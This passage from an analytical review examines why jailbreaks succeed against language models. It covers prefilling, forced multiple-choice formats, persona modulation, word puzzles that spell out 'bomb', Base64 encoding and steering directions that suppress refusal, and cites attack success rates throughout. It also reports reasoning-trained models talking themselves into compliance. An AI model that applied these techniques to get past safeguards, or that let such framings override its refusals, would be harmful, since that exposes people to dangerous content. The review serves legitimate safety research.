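Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for such a conflict inside small open models. Kwon began each reply with a short phrase of agreement and let the model continue. This technique, called prefilling, bypasses instruction-following, so it tests only the model's tendency to continue a reply that has already begun. The refusal rate of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 100% to 3%.

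Kwon then blocked the early part of the reply from drawing on the supplied words through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, but were only about 1% when Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. The most informative test used the base version of Qwen, which had no safety training. Blocking attention to the supplied words cut that model's harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. A larger base model gave a similar result.

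An opening phrase therefore strongly influences even a model with no trained refusal to overcome. Kwon concludes that the main cause is ordinary text continuation, not a mechanism that actively suppresses safety. Safety training still had an effect. When the block lowered the probability of compliance, the safety-trained model shifted about eight times as much of that probability to words of refusal as the base model did.

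These results support the part of Wei and colleagues' account in which a model continues what it has begun, and they fit the formula quite well. In a separate test with a weaker opening, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests, and the strength of its internal harm signal helped predict which ones (AUC between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction). Under the formula, the safety term would decide close cases after a weak opening but would almost always be outweighed after a strong one. However, the sample is small, and the requests also differed in topic and severity.

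Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, find more of a contest between continuing the text and refusing. They took a short phrase that invites the model to continue and moved it from inside the user's message to just after it. This sharply increased harmful answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then switched off individual attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Harmful answers became more common without some heads, which they called safety heads, and rarer without others, which they called continuation heads.

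Amplifying the heads had the opposite effect. Without amplification, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 16% of one standard set of harmful requests. That rate fell to 4% when the researchers multiplied the activity of three safety heads by five, and rose to 64% when they did the same to three continuation heads. A steering method built on these heads also worked much better than the same method with random heads.

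Deng and colleagues take this as proof of an inherent competition between the drive to continue and safety training. The heads do have opposite effects, but the researchers selected them for those effects, and many behaviours probably depend on both parts of a network that promote them and parts that inhibit them. The researchers also did not test the heads in a base model, as Kwon did with the attention block. In Llama 2 the safety heads mainly supported recognising harm, while in Qwen they mainly supported refusing.

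Both studies found that a model's general tendency to continue text can outweigh its learned tendency to refuse. Whether this counts as a conflict inside the model depends partly on how "conflict" is defined. Neither study tested format instructions, and both put words at the start of the model's reply, which ordinary chat users often cannot do. There is therefore much less evidence from inside the model that format rules can outweigh refusal, the effect that matters most for coded prompts.

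### Unusual formats as pressure or missing coverage

Wei and colleagues class the JSON rule under mismatched generalization but also call it a "style injection". It could plausibly be an example of competing objectives, because it leaves little room for a typical refusal, or of mismatched generalization, because safety training in 2023 may have included few refusals in JSON.

One way to distinguish between the two explanations is to keep the format but give the model an easy way to refuse within it. Refusals should return if the safety objective is intact and only the format prevents them, but the added option should help much less if safety training did not cover the format.

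In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions. They wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful answers and no option to decline, and tried them on 14 models, most from 2025. Models that refused a question in open form often chose an answer when the prompt required a choice. On the English questions, the average rate of seriously harmful replies rose from 5% for open questions to 52% when the prompt asked for a choice and an explanation.

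The researchers then added a fifth option, a refusal, and measured how often six of the models still gave unsafe replies to the English questions:

| Model | No refusal option | Refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

For the first five models, this is good evidence of competition. They could evidently connect these questions with refusal, and did so once refusing no longer broke the format. Llama-3.1-8B chose the new option only 2% of the time, which looks more like missing coverage. The researchers later trained it on 210 harmful questions in this format, paired with refusals, and 210 harmless ones. Unsafe replies fell from 65% to zero on 60 new harmful questions, and the model refused none of the new harmless ones.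 The extra training could have filled a gap in coverage or strengthened the safety term until it outweighed the format, so this result does not settle the cause.

The refusal option is an imperfect test because it both allows refusal and presents it to the model as a possibility. A fairer version might add a neutral option such as "none of these".

Other results from the same study suggest that a strict format is not always enough to produce harmful replies. When Chen and colleagues kept the harmful question but replaced the four answers with harmless ones, seriously harmful replies fell to 2% or less in all four models tested, although the models still chose answers. The format therefore depended on harmful options to elicit seriously harmful replies. Adding an instruction could also make unsafe replies less common. On the Chinese questions, Qwen3-Max gave unsafe replies 66% of the time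 when asked to choose and explain, but only 20% when the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure. One likely reason is that an explicit request for a procedure makes the harm more obvious and so strengthens the safety term.

Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 had the lowest rates of unsafe replies on the human-written questions, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was as high as 35% on the English ones. GPT-5's rate was as high as 83% on Chinese questions that it had generated. Those questions may be more ambiguous as well as harder to refuse, so GPT-5's rates on the two sets are not directly comparable.

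Format rules might also weaken refusal by making the task harder. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. Most of the open models became less accurate when asked for structured output, while recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. Most of the loss came from the request for a format rather than from software that enforces one, and letting the model reason freely first recovered most of it. The study did not measure refusal, but if judging harm also takes some reasoning, a demanding format could interfere with it in weaker models. Refusal would then weaken even without a gap in the training data.

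Software can also force a model to follow a format. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let developers supply a template for JSON output. At each step the system blocks every token, or piece of text, that would break the template. If the template allows only numbers and fixed choices, and none of them is an option to decline, the model cannot write a refusal however large its safety term is. Developers can avoid this by including a field or option for refusal in the template.

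## The view that a persona changes which requests the model refuses

Encoded-input jailbreaks often give the model a role, such as the cipher expert in CipherChat. That role specifies a skill or profession but not the model's values. Other roles give the model motives or values, which may imply that it would willingly answer a harmful request.

An expert persona may improve a model's ability to read encoded input. It may also make a full answer seem more helpful, because people expect experts to answer questions. The second effect is a case of competing objectives.

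A character role can also act as an instruction, since a refusal would break character. It might weaken refusal in another way if safety training mainly taught one character, the helpful assistant, to refuse. A model playing a different character may then have little trained tendency to refuse, which would shrink the safety term in the formula. This cause would be separate from competing objectives and closer to mismatched generalization, except that safety training would have missed certain characters instead of certain formats.

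Roles can also make models refuse more often. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a safety-monitor role raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%. Other roles matter less. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models roles based on gender, race, religion or disability and asked them to do ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a text was polite. These roles had less effect on refusal rates in more capable models.

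### Persona modulation in plain English

Persona modulation steers a model into a character willing to carry out the harmful request. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) tested it without encoding, so the results show what effect a persona can have on its own.

The researchers listed 43 categories of harm that AI companies prohibited and used GPT-4 to write one question for each. GPT-4 also devised five characters per question and three prompts per character. They then sampled three replies to each prompt, for a total of 1,935 per model. For comparison, they sampled 20 replies to each question asked without a character.

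| Model | Harmful replies, with role | Harmful replies, no role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 61.03% | 1.40% |
| GPT-4 | 42.48% | 0.23% |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.92% | 0.23% |

One sentence in the paper swaps the figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but the abstract and the detailed results agree with the table.

GPT-4 also judged the replies. The researchers checked its judgments against 300 replies they had labeled by hand. Of the replies it flagged as harmful, 91% were harmful, but it caught only 66% of the harmful ones, so the true rates of harmful replies are probably higher than the reported rates.

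The low rates without a role do not show that the models refused, because many of the questions were harmless as worded. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and its own safeguards kept it from making them very explicit. One asked about the roles of men and women in society. The role changed how the models answered questions like that, rather than whether they answered. The study is good evidence that a role can make a model write harmful text, but weaker evidence that a role changes which requests the model refuses.

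The rate of harmful replies, averaged across the three models, ranged from 96% for promoting xenophobia to 0% for promoting cannibalism. Each category had only one question, so these differences may reflect the questions more than the types of harm. The researchers compared their characters only with an empty system prompt, not with a harmless character described at similar length.

Persona modulation still worked on some later models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took 1,100 combinations of role and question from the same line of work and tested them on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the questions alone. None of the three was among the most capable models of its time.

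### A model as a mixture of characters

One theory of why roles work starts from pretraining. Internet text comes from many kinds of people and fictional characters, and a model must imitate them to predict it well.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot does not commit to one character in advance. They compare it to a chatbot playing twenty questions that does not choose an object at the start, but makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user has it reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, many characters may fit the start of a conversation, and each new line makes some less plausible. Shanahan and colleagues were describing models before safety training, and took no position on whether a network represents characters explicitly.

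Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior this explains.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the theory a mathematical form. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

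P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt. A prompt s changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

new odds of P₋ = [α/(1 − α)] × [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

A prompt raises the odds of the badly behaved component if that component is much more likely than the other to produce it, and leaves them unchanged if both are equally likely to produce it.

Suppose a model starts with a 0.1% chance of playing a willing character and otherwise plays a careful one. The willing character answers a harmful request 95% of the time, and the careful character 3% of the time. A competence role is twice as likely to appear in text about the willing character as in text about the careful one, and each sentence of a character role is ten times as likely. These numbers are invented, and the example treats the sentences as independent evidence.

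| Prompt | Likelihood ratio | Chance of willing character | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Competence role | 2 | 0.2% | 3% |
| Character role, one sentence | 10 | 1% | 4% |
| Character role, two sentences | 100 | 9% | 11% |
| Character role, three sentences | 1,000 | 50% | 49% |
| Character role, four sentences | 10,000 | 91% | 87% |

The competence role makes almost no difference. The character role's effect starts small and becomes large because each sentence multiplies the odds.

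Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies its odds relative to P₊ by at least e^β on average, however long the prompt becomes. They also assume that P₋ behaves badly after any prompt, with an average behavior score no higher than some negative number γ. Some prompt of about

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Since the length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, making bad behavior rarer helps only slowly. In the example, β is about 2.3, so three more sentences would offset a thousandfold cut in the willing character's starting weight.

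The theorem's important assumption is that the two parts of the model's probability distribution remain distinguishable as the prompt grows. The split itself is no evidence that a model contains characters, because any probability distribution can be split into two parts. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the parts from a real model, so they trained a version of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. Prompts sampled from this stand-in made the ordinary Llama 2 chat model behave badly within a few sentences. But they tested traits such as disagreeableness, not willingness to give dangerous instructions.

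Long conversations fit the theory less well. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost their characters and reverted to their default behavior, even when the user kept asking about the character's life. If a model's earlier lines are evidence about its character, staying in character should have strengthened the role.

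At the start of these conversations, models with a character answered more unsafe questions than models without one, but they also refused more harmless questions. Both changes narrow the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and harmless questions. Later in the conversations, models with a character refused unsafe questions more often, approaching the rate of models without one. This might be because the models tend strongly to return to the Assistant persona, or because they attend less to the role description as the conversation gets longer. Either explanation would have to be added to the simple theory.

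### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant character in the activations of three open models. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. For each of 275 roles, they had the model answer 240 questions in character and averaged its activations. They then subtracted the average for the fully played roles from the average for the model's default replies. They call the resulting direction in activation space the assistant axis.

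Professional roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the Assistant end of the axis, while ghosts, bards and other theatrical characters lie far from it. The axis also closely matches the main way activations differ between roles. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on characters that models learn in pretraining.

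Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful replies very rarely followed first replies near the Assistant end. Distance was not the only factor, because the demon role led to more harmful replies than the angel role, though both lay about equally far from the Assistant.

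That difference fits the idea that a character's values matter, but competing objectives could also explain it. A model that simply follows an instruction to play a demon would also give more harmful answers than one told to play an angel.

A conversation with Qwen 3 suggests that refusals may depend on more than the persona instruction. The first message told the model to play a character who helped with insider trading, and the model answered several unethical questions. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs, even though the original instruction was still in the conversation. The ordinary requests may have restored the Assistant persona, but an instruction may also have less effect as a conversation gets longer.

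### Adding a compliant persona directly

Researchers can also change a model's activations while it runs, a technique called steering. In June 2026, Zhong and Li used steering to add what they call a compliant persona to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*). They found the direction for this persona by comparing the models' activations under instructions to answer fully and under instructions to be evasive. They also used a refusal direction, which suppresses refusal when removed from a model's activations and induces it when added.

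Zhong and Li gave the models 313 harmful requests in plain English. They added the compliant direction at layer 20, and in some tests they also removed it at one layer by deleting the part of the activations along it. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Change to the activations | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliant direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
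| Added at 20, removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% |
| Added at 20, removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Added at 20, removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Added at 20, removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Added at 20, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

The effect was smaller in Qwen, whose refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. When the researchers removed the direction at layer 20, the rate rose to 67.1%.

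The 96.8% is less impressive than it looks, because removing the direction at layer 20 immediately deleted what the researchers had just added. Removing it at layer 18 could not undo the addition, which came later. The result at layer 22 is more informative, because two more layers had processed the change by then and removing the direction still restored most refusals. The random direction is a weak control, since it barely overlapped with the compliant one, so deleting it was unlikely to have much effect.

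The last column covers every reply that was neither a refusal nor counted as harmful. Zhong and Li call these replies "degenerate" and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic, but some may have been evasive or harmless answers. The label applied to 25.9% of Qwen's replies even without steering, and both steered models answered 50 harmless questions coherently. Over half of Llama's steered replies fell in this column, so fewer than half were harmful, even though the model had almost stopped refusing.

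Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction to the steered models. In Llama, adding it at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised them to 42.8%, and at layers 22 and 24 to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but that the persona blocks its expression in later layers.

The result at layer 14 is hard to interpret, however. Llama Guard flagged 98.1% of those replies as unsafe, but a separate judge gave them an average score of only 0.01 out of 3 for harmful information. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may have disrupted the replies in some other way.

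It is also unclear whether the direction represents a persona. The instructions for eliciting full answers combined expert roles with direct orders not to withhold information, while the opposite set told the model to refuse or evade. The direction may therefore reflect obedience to these orders more than a change of character. It was also nearly unrelated to the assistant axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

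### From steering to prompts

Steering can show that a particular internal change is enough to suppress refusal, but not that a role in a prompt causes the same change, or one as large. Zhong and Li chose the strength of the compliant direction themselves and tested refusal only with an ordinary assistant prompt.

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, found that steering and prompting can affect refusals quite differently. They changed how Llama 2 13B represented the user instead of giving the model itself a role. The model normally answered 39% of a set of disguised harmful requests, but it answered 52% when steered away from representing the user as selfish. Describing the user in the prompt mostly made the model refuse more often, even when the description was favorable and the request harmless. Only a description of the user as curious significantly increased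 its answers to harmful requests. The researchers suspect that the model was skeptical of users who vouched for their own good character.

The two methods agree better in a simpler setting. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat steering as a change in the starting odds of a persona and demonstrations as evidence that updates those odds. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers typical of a given persona, such as a narcissist. As they added questions, the model's chance of answering the next one the same way rose slowly, then sharply, and then leveled off. Steering changed when the sharp rise began. On held-out data, their formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

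This is good evidence for the Bayesian account of demonstrations, though each extra example had less effect than the simplest version of that account would predict. The questions measured whether the model would agree with statements about personality, not whether it would refuse dangerous requests. The main experiments also did not test short role descriptions.

A more direct test starts with a role prompt and then reverses the internal change that it causes. Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the assistant axis:

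h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation, v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it. If the position is below the minimum, τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. Applying the cap to several layers of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 cut harmful replies to persona-modulation prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

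Movement away from the Assistant therefore seems to cause many of the harmful replies that character roles produce, but not all of them, since about 40% remained. Some of these may occur when the model follows the role as an instruction while staying close to its usual character.

Competence roles probably depend more on instruction-following than on a change of persona. Lu and colleagues found that models given jobs such as lawyer or debugger usually took them on while still identifying themselves as AI. An expert in a code is a similar role, so it should move a model only slightly away from the Assistant persona. If it weakens refusal in a coded prompt, the more likely reasons are pressure to answer as an expert would and a better understanding of the code.

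## The view that a puzzle or game distracts the model or delays recognition

Game framing means presenting a request as a puzzle, contest or role-play and asking the model to follow the rules. It often overlaps with encoding, since decoding a message is a puzzle. In a harmless example, a user gives the model the phrase "Clever Ants Keep Eating", tells it to join the first letters, and asks how to make what they spell. The model has to work out "cake" before it can give a recipe.

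The claim that a puzzle distracts the model could mean several things. One possibility is that the puzzle sets a goal. Developers reward models for finishing the tasks that users give them, and a refusal leaves the puzzle unfinished. This is a form of competing objectives, and in the log-odds model it lowers the reference-and-helpfulness term.

The puzzle might instead use up computation the model needs to judge the request. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so solving the puzzle could leave too little. If so, a hard puzzle should make the model less likely to refuse even when the harmful request appears beside it in plain English.

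The puzzle might instead delay recognition by hiding the harmful meaning until the model has begun to answer. Even an easy puzzle could do this, but only if it conceals part of the request. The safety term would then be small when the model chooses its first words and grow later in the reply.

| Account | When the model recognises the harm | What should bring refusals back |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Possibly as soon as it reads the prompt | A way to finish the puzzle without a harmful answer |
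| Capacity | Late or never, especially with hard puzzles | An easier puzzle or a more capable model |
| Delay | After it has begun to answer | Solving the puzzle before answering |

### A word assembled from initial letters

The best evidence for delay comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a prompt like the cake example, except that the initials spelled "bomb". The prompt also told the model to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step. Haiku wrote the word, began a sentence about making a bomb and named some ingredients. In the next sentence, it refused to give details.

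The researchers built a more readable approximation of the network from features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They mapped how these features influenced one another on this prompt, then checked the map by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

In a direct request in plain English, traced for comparison, features for "bomb" and the word "make" together activated features for making a bomb. The bomb-making features then activated features for harmful requests, which led to the "I" that usually opens Haiku's refusals.

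With the puzzle, Haiku did not go through these steps before writing "bomb". Each word in the phrase separately promoted its own part of the output, and these contributions added up to the right word, though Haiku had about a 10% chance of misspelling it. The model never combined the letters into an internal representation of "bomb", so at this stage it had no opportunity to recognise the request as harmful.

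Writing the word did not trigger a refusal either. Two features that may relate to harm or refusal responded to the word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their peak levels for the direct request. Haiku then restated the request, mostly through simple copying and grammar. Bomb-making features became active only on this restatement, at about 80% of their level for the direct request.

Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku had represented the topic but had not yet connected it with the request for instructions. To test this, they activated one of the bomb-making features early, on the decoded word, at ten times its later strength. This activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Strengthening features for bombs in general never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. Making the connection can therefore be enough to cause refusal, but such a strong intervention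 cannot show that its absence was the only reason Haiku complied.

After the restatement, Haiku had recognised the request at some level, but it still had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. One word later, that chance was about 30%. Once it had named the first ingredient, Haiku was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the clause or sentence ended. Harmful-request features then combined with features for the start of a new sentence to produce "However" and a refusal. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes the lapse partly to a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms.

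The case therefore supports delayed recognition as the explanation for the start of the reply, and competing objectives, specifically the objective of continuing fluently, as the explanation for the rest of the sentence. It gives little support to the capacity account, because Haiku nearly always solved the puzzle. The study did not test whether finishing the puzzle acted as a goal. Mismatched generalization could also contribute, since Haiku's safety training may have linked refusal to requests that name their subject openly.

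This evidence comes from one model and one prompt, which the researchers chose because their method worked on it. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even here, it couldn't show why the decoded word failed to trigger a refusal. The delay also depended on the phrase's exact wording. Replacing one word with another that had the same initial made Haiku likely to refuse just after restating the request.

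A follow-up shows that solving a word puzzle does not always weaken refusal. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, Chen and Lindsey gave Haiku the same word split into four separate letters. This time Haiku combined the letters internally before answering and refused, as the delay account predicts.

Haiku also refused a harmless question about how to detect a bomb when the word "bomb" was spelled out in this way, and replied as though the user had asked how to create one. It answered the same question when the word was hidden in the initials of a phrase. The traced features suggest that Haiku had begun a refusal and then named a harmful activity because the sentence required one, so the need to complete a sentence grammatically can prolong a refusal as well as an answer.

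Delay cannot explain why Haiku refused more often with the spelled-out word than with the ordinary word. The researchers speculate that Haiku had learned to refuse similar jailbreaks during training, but they found no direct evidence of this. Conversely, *WordGame* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the success of word games to safety data that hardly covers them.

### Whether puzzles use up capacity

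Extra tasks can make models less accurate. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) kept reasoning problems fixed and varied how the prompt presented them to five open models. Adding a counting task lowered average accuracy on mathematics problems from 88.3% to 82.2%. Asking the models to remember three words had almost no effect on mathematics but lowered accuracy on analogies by 6.5 percentage points.

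Scrambling the statements from several problems together lowered accuracy much more, from 89.5% to 55.1% on mathematics, even though it added no content. The models seem to have had more trouble piecing together scattered information than doing a second task. A puzzle that splits up a request might therefore interfere more than an unrelated puzzle placed beside the request.

Format rules can similarly reduce performance. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), adding them lowered every model's score on a general-knowledge test by about 6 to 10 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, solved 93% of single mathematics problems, but only 27% of sets of three when it also had to follow a format rule. Because the number of problems also changed, the rule may account for only part of the drop.

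Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much accuracy models lose under actual jailbreak templates. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score. They defined the loss as

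1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy across the 28 jailbreaks, for the least and most capable Claude configurations tested.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
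| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| **Average loss** | **33.1%** | **7.7%** |

Nearly two thirds of the average loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios, where the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to the question. On the other four benchmarks, the model's average loss was about 3.5%.

Much of the performance loss in weaker models probably comes from failing to decode the question rather than from distraction. In transcripts from three models on GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues found that decoding success correlated strongly with precision on the task (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

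Decoding failure is unlikely to explain all of the losses. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to cause larger losses (ρ = 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings), including among the nine that did not use ciphers (ρ = 0.72). Losses were also larger on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, than on WMDP Bio, which mainly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that complex jailbreaks may compete with multi-step reasoning for the same capacity, but they did not test this directly. Longer templates may also be harder for other reasons, such as combining several techniques.

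More importantly for jailbreaks, the study measured how well models answered harmless questions, not whether they refused harmful ones. A model could lose a third of its accuracy on difficult science questions and still recognise an obviously harmful request. If capacity affects refusal, the results suggest that templates of this kind should overload newer models less than older ones.

Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested the link between computation and refusal more directly in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. They studied small models that pass text through the same block of layers several times, so a user can reduce the computation without changing the model. Cutting one model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, from four passes to two lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77.5% to 69.2% and raised its rate of harmful answers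 from 3.8% to 20.5%.

With one pass instead of four, the harm gap fell from 0.83 to 0.13. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 after four passes. This is evidence against the simplest capacity account, in which the model has too little computation left to recognise harm. The model may need little computation to recognise harm but more to turn that recognition into a refusal.

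Even that weaker version is uncertain. The models had safety training only at full depth, so the shorter settings were also unfamiliar. With one pass, a model's harm gap was 0.118 after further safety training at full depth, and 0.399 when the researchers varied the depth during this training. So part of the problem was a lack of training at low depth rather than a lack of computation. The prompts also contained no puzzles, and removing passes reduces computation for everything the model does, which may not resemble the effect of a competing task.

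Larger models also seem to have limited room for some kinds of reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an internal workspace in Claude that holds only a few dozen concepts at a time. When researchers removed its contents, Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. Judging a plainly worded request may be more like classification, while connecting a decoded word with the rest of a request takes several steps. If so, a puzzle could make it harder for a model to recognize a hidden request without affecting how well it recognizes a plain one.

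That is still a conjecture, because the experiments did not test whether models refuse encoded requests. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports some competition for access to the workspace, but leaves open how closely this competition resembles the sharp competition seen in the brain.

Long reasoning may also weaken refusal without exhausting any fixed capacity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that, in an open-weight model, an internal signal linked to refusal weakened as harmless puzzle reasoning grew longer.

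### Finishing the puzzle as a goal

Researchers could test the goal account by keeping the puzzle and the harmful request the same and changing only what counts as finishing. In one version, the model would only have to solve the puzzle, while in the other it would also have to answer the request. If the goal matters, the model should refuse more often when solving the puzzle is enough. The multiple-choice experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to this test, since most of the models they retested rarely gave unsafe replies once the rules allowed a refusal. But their questions stated the harmful content openly, so the result may not apply to puzzles that hide it.

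Models trained to solve problems also provide indirect evidence. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models given extra training on reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of a standard set of harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for between 60% and 95%, even though the requests were in plain English and contained no jailbreak.

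In many of these cases, the model found a reason not to refuse, for example by assuming that the user was a security professional. In more than 85% of the cases where it did so, its reasoning also correctly identified the request as harmful. The goal account predicts that a model will comply despite recognizing the harm. Training on problems that always call for a solution may have strengthened a general tendency to do whatever the user asks.

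However, recognition changed as the model reasoned. In a detailed example from s1.1-7B, an internal measure of perceived harm fell as the model made more excuses, and artificially raising this measure could bring refusals back. A drive to complete the task may therefore work partly by making the request seem less harmful, which would weaken the safety term as well as strengthen the pressure to answer.

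The extra training also changed the models' weights, which a puzzle in a prompt does not do. Yong and Bach's results show that practice in solving harmless problems can weaken refusal, but they don't show that an unmodified model complies with a harmful request because it is trying to finish a game.

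## Whether the encoding or the surrounding instructions cause compliance

Researchers can separate the effect of an encoding from that of its template by testing each request plain and encoded, with and without the template. If the encoding causes compliance, encoded requests should succeed without the template, and if the template causes it, plain requests should succeed inside the template. The two may also have little effect alone but a large effect together, or either one may be enough. Three studies ran parts of this comparison, with different results.

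### Base64 with and without instructions

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested their Base64 prompt with different parts removed. The full prompt identified the request as Base64 and told the model to reply in Base64. One version dropped the reply instruction, another dropped all the instructions, and a third kept the reply instruction but left the request in plain English. The table shows the share of the 32 harmful requests that got a harmful answer with each version.

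| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Plain request, reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Base64 request, no instructions | 16% | 3% |
| Base64 request, identified as Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 request, identified as Base64, reply in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 with a required opening and a ban on refusal words | 56% | 66% |

GPT-4 gave three harmful answers when only the request was in Base64, two when only the reply had to be in Base64, and eleven with both. At least six of those eleven requests therefore succeeded only with the combination, even if the five successes with Base64 on one side were all on different requests. For Claude, the same reasoning gives at least eleven out of twelve. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, because no count for the GPT models changed by more than one when the researchers repeated the Base64 tests.

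The log-odds formula predicts part of this jump. When a model strongly refuses a request, weakening its resistance can have little effect on how often it complies, but weakening it again by the same amount has a larger effect. If the two changes added up in log-odds, GPT-4 would have given harmful answers to about 18% of the requests, roughly half the observed 34%. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single harmful answer to the plain requests.

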